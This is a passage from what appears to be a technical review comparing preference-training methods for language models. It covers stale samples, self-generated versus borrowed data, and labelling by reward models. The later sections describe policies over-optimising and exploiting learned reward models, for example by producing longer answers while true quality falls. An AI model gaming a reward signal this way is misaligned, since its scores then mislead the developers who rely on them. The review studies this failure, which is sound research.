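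On mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the known one. For every DPO pair, the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect response at random, and they skipped problems where the model's answers were all right or all wrong. These are the accuracies on three test sets, in per cent:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
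| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, $s=1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO trails GRPO by 4.4 points on Math500 and 2.4 on NuminaMath. When its data is refreshed every 100 updates, DPO is slightly ahead on all three tests. Every DPO run uses the same loss, so the offline deficit here came from the data. On Math500, the differences among the last four rows are within about one reported standard error. Those errors come from sampling 50 answers per problem, not from repeating the training.

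For open-ended instructions, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. GRPO used the scores themselves, while DPO trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. Two judges then assessed the trained models:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
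|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, $s=1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s=1$ | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. The paper's main table seems to swap the headings of the two middle columns; the format of the error bars and a second table show which is which.)

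Offline DPO is 16 to 22 points behind GRPO on every measure. Online DPO beats GRPO on three of the four and loses by 3.9 points on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, online DPO wins by 5.1 points, so which method ranks first on Arena-Hard depends on the judge. The GPT-4o scores on Arena-Hard are the only ones that rise with every increase in refresh rate. On the other three measures, DPO at $s=10$ does about as well as at $s=1$.

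DPO tolerated less staleness on this task than on mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues found $s=100$ too unstable to use. One pass over the 1,000 prompts takes only 32 updates, so at $s=100$ the model would train on each prompt three times before the sampling model changed. The mathematics data had about 261,000 problems, which may be why the same interval did no harm there.

They also tried to get more out of each batch of maths responses by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, and by adding the GRPO loss to this version of DPO. Neither made a substantial difference. However, keeping DPO's reference policy fixed raised the risk that answers would become very short and accuracy would fall. Xu and colleagues' BPO also did better with a reference policy that was updated during training.

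### Reinforcement learning loses more as samples age

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DPO at several refresh rates but GRPO at only one, so their results can't show which method tolerates stale data better. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison with PPO, RLOO and online DPO in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. They treated a larger reward model as the true judge, using it to label the training data for a smaller reward model and to score the finished policies' summaries against human-written ones.

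In each round, the current policy generated enough responses for $N$ updates of 512 samples each and was then trained on them one batch at a time. By the last update of a round, the samples were $N-1$ updates old. Every run lasted 256 updates, so there were 256 rounds at $N=1$ and only four at $N=64$. Training with a large $N$ is therefore close to iterative training.

PPO outperformed RLOO and Online DPO when training was fully on-policy. Its win rate hardly changed between $N=1$ and $N=2$ but dropped considerably as $N$ rose further. RLOO's win rate also dropped, even though the researchers had modified it to cope with old samples. Online DPO tolerated stale data much better. At $N=4$ it reached a higher win rate with less drift from the starting model, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. The ranking reversed within a single experiment that used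 the same model, task and reward model throughout.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether DPO tolerates stale data better because it trains on two responses per prompt. They drew two responses per prompt and fine-tuned the model on the better one. This method also deteriorated with stale data, which suggests that DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one.

The reversal depends partly on the length of training. When Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted PPO's win rate against its drift from the starting model, runs at every $N$ fell on roughly the same curve. Stale data slowed PPO's progress along the curve but didn't change the trade-off, so more updates might recover some of the loss. They also found that larger policies tolerated stale data better. With online DPO, the 410-million-parameter model did much worse at some high values of $N$, while the 2.8-billion-parameter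 model stayed close to its best even at $N=64$. Enlarging the reward model had no such effect. They tested the effect of size only with DPO, so it is unclear whether a larger PPO model would catch up.

For DPO, data that are one update old seem to cost almost nothing. Noukhovitch and colleagues built a system that writes the next batch while it trains on the previous one, and compared it with ordinary online training:

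| Task and model | Online DPO | One update behind | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 57.2% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Rho 1B | 52.2% | 52.6% | 41% |

The chat figures are win rates against human-written answers with GPT-4o as judge, and the GSM8K figures are accuracies.

### Why old samples hurt policy gradients

PPO, RLOO and GRPO all estimate how a small change to the current policy would change its expected reward. That estimate needs samples from the current policy. If an older version wrote a response, the method has to reweight it by

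$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

This ratio is a product over the tokens in the response, so small changes compound. If the policy makes each token of a 500-token response just 1% more likely than before, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. In a batch of 100 responses where one has a weight of 145 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 2.8, and that one response determines most of the update.

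Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that this happens in practice with REINFORCE and GRPO. A collapse in the effective sample size reliably predicted noisier updates. They lowered the learning rate whenever the effective sample size fell, which kept training stable on samples up to 128 steps old.

DPO needs no such weights because its derivation doesn't depend on where the responses came from. Old pairs can still be less useful, since they may no longer include the mistakes the current policy makes, but they don't make updates explode.

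PPO and GRPO limit the effect of stale data by clipping. Once a token's probability has moved more than about 20% in the direction the update favours, the token stops contributing. When the samples are old enough, clipping also discards much of the useful signal. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter maths model at a staleness of 1,024. With the usual clipping range, accuracy levelled off early. A much wider range, which let the ratio of new to old probability rise to 5, restored fast early learning. The paper traces the remaining instability to updates that push down responses the policy would not normally write.

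Other work suggests that a better algorithm can prevent much of the performance loss from stale data. *GAC* (2026) trained models with several methods on samples 16 updates old and tested them on seven reasoning benchmarks. On Qwen3-8B, its corrected version of GRPO averaged 53.7%, against 53.8% for ordinary GRPO on fresh samples, while two earlier corrections scored four to five points lower. With samples 32 updates old, uncorrected GRPO collapsed but the corrected version remained stable. PPO's steep decline in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiment may therefore overstate how badly a current reinforcement-learning system would do on stale data.

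Stale samples still reduce performance in most comparisons. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) raised the number of updates per batch of responses from 4 to 16, and average accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested, with or without the paper's correction. Accuracy fell even though the paper's test still accepted 80% to 95% of the tokens as effectively on-policy. Long responses contain many tokens, so even a small share of off-policy ones can affect training.

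Counting updates is a crude way to compare staleness between papers, because one update with a large learning rate can move the policy further than ten with a small one. Samples in the same batch can also differ in age. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time spent generating a response from the time the response then waits for the trainer. Harder problems tend to need longer responses, so discarding the oldest samples may discard the hardest problems. GRPO has a further delay, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because it can't use any response until the whole group for that prompt is complete. DPO has the same delay if it picks the best and worst of several responses. In a test where the delay depends on response length, the modified GRPO in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) outperformed ordinary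 GRPO and other corrections.

### Some tasks barely reward freshness

The case for fresh samples once rested heavily on *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which separated two ingredients that had often appeared together, on-policy sampling and a negative gradient. A loss has a negative gradient if it actively pushes down the probability of some responses, as the losses in DPO, IPO and PPO do but imitation of good answers does not.

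They built artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on the length of the response, so that they could control how far the best responses were from the model's usual ones:

| Task | Best responses under the starting model | Effect of fresher samples on PPO | Offline DPO against offline imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write as little as possible | Unlikely | Faster and better learning | DPO well ahead |
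| Write as little as possible, with mostly very short responses in the training pairs | Unlikely | Faster and better learning, with larger gaps in the learned reward | DPO well ahead |
| Write an answer of average length | Common | Almost none | About level |

On both tasks where the model had to change a lot, DPO with fresh samples beat offline DPO, reinforcement learning and imitation with fresh samples. On the average-length task, all the methods did about equally well. The task therefore affects whether there is any ranking to transfer. An offline comparison on a task that the starting model nearly solves could show a tie between methods that would differ clearly on a harder task.

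Tajwar and colleagues give one explanation for why on-policy sampling and negative gradients help. Both tend to concentrate probability on a few good responses, while imitation pushes the model to give some probability to every good response in the data. Concentrating probability leads to a high reward faster when good responses are rare. With a real preference dataset and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, they again found that fresher samples gave higher rewards, for REINFORCE and for a form of weighted imitation.

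They also found that reusing a response has a different effect from using it late. PPO got worse when samples waited in a long queue, but eight updates on each sample worked about as well as one. When the model was trained to imitate the best of several responses, two updates per sample worked better than one, but many more did harm. Noukhovitch and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with online DPO. At the two smaller model sizes, two or three updates per batch gave a higher win rate for the same number of samples, but the model drifted further from its starting point.

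### Weak models can learn more from borrowed data

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice...*, ran the controlled test that was missing from the SimPO and POWER comparisons. They trained the same starting model on borrowed UltraFeedback responses or on its own responses to the same prompts, and PairRM labelled both. They then trained a second round in the same two ways. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for DPO:

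| Data in each round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Borrowed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Borrowed, then borrowed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Borrowed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own, then borrowed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
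| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama, which had already been through full chat training, always gained more from its own responses than from borrowed ones. The three weakest models did better with borrowed responses in all nine matched comparisons, though many of those differences are too small to mean much individually. Zephyr, which had been through only supervised fine-tuning, did best when trained on borrowed responses first and its own afterwards. This beat two rounds of training on its own responses by 14 points.

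Sun and colleagues propose that a model goes through two stages. It first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality examples close to what it can already write. They estimate the stage by measuring how often PairRM scores the model's own response above one from another source. The paper's printed formula gives the opposite share, but its results only make sense if the share is computed as described here. The share was 62% for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. A threshold of 50% correctly predicted the better data source in 14 of the 15 comparisons in the table, failing only for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own responses.

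Much of this has a simpler explanation, which is that a model should learn from whichever source gives better responses. Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama, which were better than the borrowed ones but less varied. In the first round, Llama's responses raised Zephyr's score by only 5.4 points, against 12.7 for the borrowed data, so quality alone can't account for the early gains. After a round on borrowed data, Llama's responses added 8.6 points and Zephyr's own added 12.5. Without the length correction, these two sources finished level, at 37.0% and 36.9%. At that stage, good responses from another model gave most of the gain from fresh data.

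The experiment also gives a small test of transfer, because Sun and colleagues repeated it for three of the models with SLiC:

| Model and data | DPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, borrowed | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| Llama, own | 34.0 | 31.1 |
| Llama, own twice | 44.5 | 39.5 |
| Zephyr, borrowed | 20.8 | 17.7 |
| Zephyr, own | 13.7 | 15.3 |
| Zephyr, own twice | 19.2 | 19.9 |

Changing the data reverses the order of DPO and SLiC on both models, but in opposite directions. On each model, DPO wins with the data that suit the model better, and SLiC wins with the other data. Most of the gaps are one to three points and come from single training runs, so they may be noise. The gap was larger when Llama trained on borrowed data and then on its own data. SLiC fell sharply to 12.7%, while DPO reached 40.6%.

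### Chosen responses matter more than rejected ones

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied what makes a preference pair useful. They collected five responses of different quality for each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. Improving the chosen response while keeping the worst response as the rejected one raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected response while keeping the best response as the chosen one had less effect, with scores between 33.6% and 36.5%.

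This limits what self-generated data can do. If a weak model's best attempt is worse than a borrowed answer, switching to its own samples lowers the quality of the chosen responses. This explanation fits the results for Phi-2 and Qwen, but not those on mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues' chosen answers there were correct at every refresh rate, and fresher samples still helped. One likely reason is that a better model solves some problems the starting model always got wrong, and those problems then yield usable pairs.

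Making only the rejected responses fresh has a limited effect. Pan and colleagues prove that if the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones, DPO approximately becomes supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. When $\beta\rho$ is small, the DPO gradient for a pair is about

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

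The second term of the gradient averages to zero when $y_l$ is sampled from $\pi_\theta$ itself, because a policy's probabilities always sum to one. This leaves the gradient of imitation plus a small term that keeps the policy near the reference. In their experiment, this form of online DPO scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning. On a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%. The gradients of IPO and SLiC point in the same direction as DPO's when the margin is near zero, so this kind of experiment would be a poor way to distinguish the losses.

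A small share of fresh rejected responses can still help, especially when the chosen responses are good. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy, the score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

### Where the ranking crosses over

A method's place in the ranking depends on how well it does with fresh samples and on how fast it deteriorates as they age. PPO was better than DPO on the first count and worse on the second. Suppose method A leads B by $d$ points when $N=1$, and that each doubling of $N$ costs A $a$ points and B only $b$. A's lead is then

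$$d-(a-b)\log_2 N$$

and it disappears at $N=2^{d/(a-b)}$. With invented values of $d=2$, $a=1.5$ and $b=0.5$, the methods are level at $N=4$, and by $N=64$ A is four points behind. If a better correction for stale samples cut A's loss per doubling to 1 point, the crossover would move to $N=16$. The straight-line decline is a simplification, although Noukhovitch and colleagues did describe PPO's decline as roughly logarithmic.

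On current evidence, online DPO loses the least performance when samples are stale, while PPO and RLOO lose much more unless something corrects for the staleness. GRPO performs about as well as DPO on fresh samples but also needs a correction on old ones. Among the preference losses tested by Guo and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, IPO gained the most from on-policy data and DPO the least. An offline comparison would therefore tend to overrate DPO relative to both IPO and reinforcement learning, and this bias should shrink as the developer refreshes the samples less often. These experiments cover IPO only on fully offline and fully on-policy data, and they don't measure how well SimPO or KTO tolerates stale data.

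## What changes when a reward model labels the data, round after round?

Each round of training produces new responses that need labels. People can't label hundreds of thousands of responses per round, so developers usually use a reward model. Reward models make mistakes, and a policy that keeps training on their scores tends to produce more of the responses they score too highly. A loss that ranks first with accurate labels may therefore not rank first with a reward model's labels.

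### A contest with a known judge

Most comparisons of losses train on one judge's preferences and test on another's. A low score can then mean that a method learned badly or that it learned preferences the test judge doesn't share. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) removed this ambiguity by treating one strong reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true judge. The same model labelled the training data and scored the finished models. The idea of using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

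Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 responses from a larger NVIDIA model. Each fine-tuned model then wrote several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The response the judge ranked highest became the chosen response and a random one became the rejected response, so every offline run here is a single pass over self-generated data. The final score is the share of prompts on which the judge ranks the trained model's answer above the starting model's. They measured it on 1,024 new prompts of the same kind and on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, which come from a different source.

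DPO and SimPO finished close together offline, and their order changed with model size. At 8B, SimPO led by 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, well inside the margin of error. At 70B, DPO led by 5.2 points, but each 70B result comes from a single run, and the two models' average rewards differed by only 0.02. KTO trailed both at each size, by 4.7 to 14.0 points. The random choice of rejected responses may have hurt KTO because it treats every rejected response as bad, even a good one, whereas a pairwise loss only requires the chosen response to be better.

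### Two losses that use the size of the reward gap

DPO, IPO, SLiC, SimPO and KTO all learn which response won but not by how much. A reward model's scores contain that information too, and Sun and colleagues tested two losses that use it. Write $g$ for the judge's reward gap on a pair, multiplied by a scale $\eta$:

$$g=\eta\,\big[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big]$$

The first loss is based on a KL divergence and the second on squared error:

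$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sigma(g)\log\frac{\sigma(g)}{\sigma(\beta\rho)}+\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(g)}{1-\sigma(\beta\rho)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sq}}=\tfrac12(\beta\rho-g)^2$$

The KL-based and squared-error losses are both smallest when $\beta\rho=g$, so a pair with a wide reward gap gets a large target margin and a near-tie gets a small one. The KL-based loss becomes DPO if every gap is infinite, and the squared-error loss becomes IPO if every pair has the same gap.

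Before the policy reaches the target, the two losses have different slopes with respect to $\beta\rho$. The slope is $\sigma(\beta\rho)-\sigma(g)$ for the KL-based loss and $\beta\rho-g$ for the squared-error loss. At the start of training $\rho$ is zero, so a pair with $g=1$ has slopes of −0.23 and −1, and a pair with $g=10$ has slopes of −0.50 and −10. A few pairs with very wide gaps can therefore dominate a squared-error update, while the KL-based loss limits each pair's influence.

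Both losses also work with more than two responses per prompt. When the responses come from the current policy, the squared-error version is RLOO with the KL penalty subtracted from each reward. The table gives win rates over the starting model. These two losses used four responses per prompt.

| Method | Labels | 8B, user prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, user prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
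| DPO, offline | True judge | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO, offline | True judge | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO, offline | True judge | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| KL-based, offline | True judge | 70.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Squared error, offline | True judge | 60.1 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| KL-based, online | True judge | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Squared error (RLOO), online | True judge | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
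| KL-based, online | Learned reward model | 57.3 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
| Squared error (RLOO), online | Learned reward model | 57.3 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

When the true judge labels the data, the two losses rank in the same order offline and online. On AlpacaEval, the KL-based loss wins at 8B by 72.3% to 63.8% offline and 77.9% to 74.8% online, and at 70B by 81.0% to 73.4% offline and 85.5% to 76.1% online. It also wins all four comparisons on user prompts. The size of its lead transfers less well. On user prompts, it fell from 10.1 points offline to 0.7 online at 8B, but rose from 1.0 to 7.2 at 70B.

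This is one of the clearer cases of transfer in the literature, but two methods would finish in the same order half the time by chance. The tuning also favoured the winner, the KL-based loss. The target margin for a reward gap of 1 is $\eta/\beta$, and in the online 70B runs the search covered values from 1,000 to 10,000 for the KL-based loss but only 33 to 1,000 for RLOO. Part of the KL-based loss's lead may therefore come from its larger targets. Larger targets might not have helped RLOO, though, because several of its runs crashed partway through training and none of the KL-based runs did.

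### A learned labeller reverses the comparison

Few developers can query the true judge at will. If the judge is a group of people, the developer has a fixed set of their labels and must train a reward model to imitate their judgments. Sun and colleagues simulated this by training a reward model on the same preference data and using it to score the online samples.

The online methods then barely improved on the starting model. They scored between 52% and 59%, below every offline method at the same model size. On AlpacaEval at 8B, the KL-based loss gained 5.6 points from going online with the true judge but dropped 13.8 points with the learned reward model. At 70B, it gained 4.5 points with the true judge and dropped 28.8 with the learned reward model. During training, the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. Even these scores may be too high, because the team picked checkpoints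 by the true judge's score on validation prompts, and a developer without that judge might have stopped training too late.

The offline methods had labels from the true judge. This is a fair comparison for a developer with a fixed set of human labels, since the reward model learned from the same data. But it doesn't show how the offline methods would do if the learned reward model labelled their pairs too. It also doesn't show that learned reward models always fail online. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO gained a great deal from a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The NVIDIA team describes its own reward model as naively trained and concludes that online methods need a strong one.

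The learned labeller also removed the difference between the two losses, whose ranking had held when training moved from offline to online. At 70B, the KL-based loss led RLOO by 9.4 points on AlpacaEval with the true judge but trailed it by 1.6 with the learned reward model. At 8B, the two tied on user prompts.

### The online advantage shrinks over three rounds

Sun and colleagues also trained a 70B model over three rounds, using the true judge to label responses and the KL-based loss throughout. Each round started from the previous round's model, which also became the new reference policy. The offline version generated and labelled all its responses at the start of a round, while the online version generated new ones at every step.

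| Round | AlpacaEval win rate, offline | AlpacaEval win rate, online | AlpacaEval reward, offline | AlpacaEval reward, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | 85.5% | 5.894 | 5.992 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% | 5.980 | 6.060 |
| 3 | 92.2% | 93.8% | 6.051 | 6.157 |

Online training's lead in win rate fell from 6.2 points to 1.6 on AlpacaEval, and from 9.8 points to slightly below zero on user prompts. Part of this drop is a ceiling effect, because win rates above 90% have little room to differ. Average rewards have no such ceiling. The gap in average reward fell from 0.163 to 0.075 on user prompts, but on AlpacaEval it was 0.098 in the first round and 0.106 in the third. Repeated rounds seem to provide most of the benefit of online sampling on prompts like those in training, but it's less clear that they do on other prompts.

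Running more rounds also mattered far more than the choice between DPO and SimPO. At 8B, offline DPO's AlpacaEval win rate rose over three rounds from 68.6% to 81.2% and then 84.5%, higher than either online method reached in one round. The later rounds used new prompts, so some of that gain comes from extra data.

### Over-optimisation

The true judge labelled all of those rounds. When the labeller is imperfect, as ArmoRM was in Rashidinejad and Tian's three rounds, its errors can accumulate, and they may affect some losses more than others.

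Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found it in purely offline training with DPO, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each loss, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the policy drifted from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. With weak regularisation, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data.

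A curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these results. It gives the quality gained as

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the set-up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The gain is gone at $d=e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the exact shape shouldn't carry much weight.

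IPO was the least prone to this decline. It drifted less at the same $\beta$, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. DPO and SLiC behaved alike. This fits the losses, since only IPO's loss penalises a pair for exceeding its target margin. The evidence is fairly good for offline training of small models, but Rafailov and colleagues ran no later rounds. In the online comparison by He and colleagues, IPO came last on two of three tasks, so the protection may not carry over.

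In offline training, preference pairs leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two labels, one preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when the log-probabilities of A and B have changed by the same amount, regardless of C's probability. A policy that puts almost all its probability on C, which no judge has scored, therefore achieves the same minimum loss as one that splits its probability between A and B. A new round of sampling would show C to the labeller, so iteration can correct this kind of error if the labeller judges C properly.

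The results in *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) fit this account. In its summarisation runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, offline DPO and iterative DPO scored almost the same with the learned reward model, at 2.40 and 2.37. But GPT-4 chose the offline model's summaries over human ones 53.7% of the time, against 63.1% for the iterative model, and the offline model had drifted more than twice as far from its reference model.

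A developer can also retrain the reward model in each round on the policy's latest responses. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds with PPO and a 410-million-parameter policy, using a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward. In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had drifted far enough. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large drift, although some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still lists over-optimisation in DPO-type methods and diminishing returns from retraining reward models as problems.

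The policy used to start each round also mattered. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the supervised model every round. When they continued from the latest policy, as Sun and colleagues did with their true judge, a policy that had over-optimised early never recovered. The experiment used only PPO, so it doesn't rank preference losses, but it suggests that if a loss over-optimises in the first round, the harm may persist in later rounds.

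Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that the more strongly they regularised offline DPO, the more the policy exploited the reward model in later online training, even though stronger regularisation would seem an obvious precaution. Their evidence is weak. They compared only three values of $\beta$, which would fall in the reported order by chance one time in six. They also raised the online KL penalty along with $\beta$, so the offline stage was not all that changed. Finally, their measure of exploitation counts only the moments when the learned reward exceeded the true one, although the true reward was higher for most of training.

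### Answers get longer

Longer answers are the most visible form of over-optimisation. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this growth in stages, starting with a single pass of DPO on Mistral 7B, using UltraFeedback prompts and responses ranked by PairRM. When they trained on the model's own responses instead of those from other models, the average answer grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 8.8 points, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 2.9, so correcting for length removed about two thirds of the apparent gain.

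Next they split the same total number of pairs into more, shorter rounds. Performance improved, and the answers grew even longer. Stronger starting models were generally less affected by this growth in length than weaker ones, and both versions of Mistral 7B they tried were badly affected.

They then compared losses over several rounds on Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. SimPO's scores rose fastest, but its answers became much longer than any other method's. This is surprising because SimPO divides by length and gave shorter answers in Meng and colleagues' single pass with ArmoRM labels. Much of SimPO's offline advantage is on length-controlled scores, so that advantage could shrink if later rounds make its answers longer than other methods'.

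This evidence is only suggestive. Shen and colleagues tuned each method, but they tried values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 for DPO, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.003 worked best for chat with Llama 8B. A larger $\beta$ regularises DPO more strongly, so the model changes less per round in every respect, including the length of its responses. With a smaller $\beta$, DPO might have improved as quickly as SimPO and become as wordy.

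Their own loss, AIPO, changes DPO in two ways:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho-\alpha\beta\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)-\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\qquad s_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The quantity $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ measures how strongly the reference policy already favours the chosen response. The loss requires a wider margin when the reference policy agrees with the reward model and a narrower one when it disagrees. Long responses have lower total log-probability, so $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ tends to be negative when the chosen response is the longer one, which reduces the pair's gradient weight. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, the initial weight is 0.38 at $s_{\mathrm{ref}}=-100$ and 0.62 at $s_{\mathrm{ref}}=100$, compared with 0.50 for DPO. The last term of the loss trains the policy to imitate the chosen response,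 which stops its probabilities for both responses from sinking.

In the ablation, changing only the margin gave competitive scores with much shorter answers than SimPO's. Adding the imitation term to ordinary DPO made little difference, but adding it to the modified loss clearly improved scores at a given length. AIPO's advantage over SPPO, the self-play method, depended on the starting model. On Llama 3 8B, AIPO scored 46.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with slightly shorter answers than SPPO, which scored 38.8%. On Mistral 7B, AIPO led by only 1.1 points, and its answers were 12% longer.

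The model that labels the data affects answer length as much as the loss does. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) lists average answer lengths for SPPO and GPO, a closely related loss, after three rounds on Llama 3 8B. One labeller is a standard reward model, which gives each response a single score. The other is a general preference model, which compares responses along several dimensions and can represent cyclic preferences. Both labellers were trained on the same dataset.

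| Loss and size of labeller | Standard reward model | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8B | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| GPO, 2B | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| GPO, 8B | 1,969 | 3,249 |

With a standard reward model, the two losses produced answers within about 1% of each other in length. Changing the labeller lengthened the answers by 17% to 65%, and with the larger preference model, the gap in length between the two losses also widened. The length of the answers a loss produces in repeated training therefore depends partly on the labeller.

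### Less variety, and pairs too alike to teach much

Iterative training needs a model that gives varied answers to the same prompt, because otherwise the best and worst samples hardly differ. Continued training can reduce that variety. In Wolf and colleagues' runs, policies carried over from one round to the next became less random, which left later rounds less room to improve them.

Repeated DPO doesn't always narrow a model's word choices immediately. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave a small Qwen model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then trained it with DPO for several rounds to prefer its own latest answers to the original model's. The trait grew stronger when each round continued from the previous round's model, and mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original. The spread of the model's word choices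 rose at first and fell only in the runs where its writing became incoherent. The experiment used no reward model, so it is closer to a case where users always favour the newest version than to ordinary iterative training.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) applied up to six rounds of DPO to a model that describes another model's internal activations in words. Individual descriptions became more repetitive, but descriptions of different inputs stayed distinct from one another. All the preference-loss experiments in these studies used DPO, so they don't test IPO, which might preserve more variety because it aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, while DPO keeps pushing that margin wider.

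Self-generated pairs are alike even before training narrows the model. Shen and colleagues scored the similarity of chosen and rejected responses at 0.86 for a model's own pairs and 0.64 for UltraFeedback's. They also measured the average log-probability per token:

| Source of pairs | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | −1.140 | −1.927 | 0.787 |
| The model's own | −0.268 | −0.271 | 0.003 |

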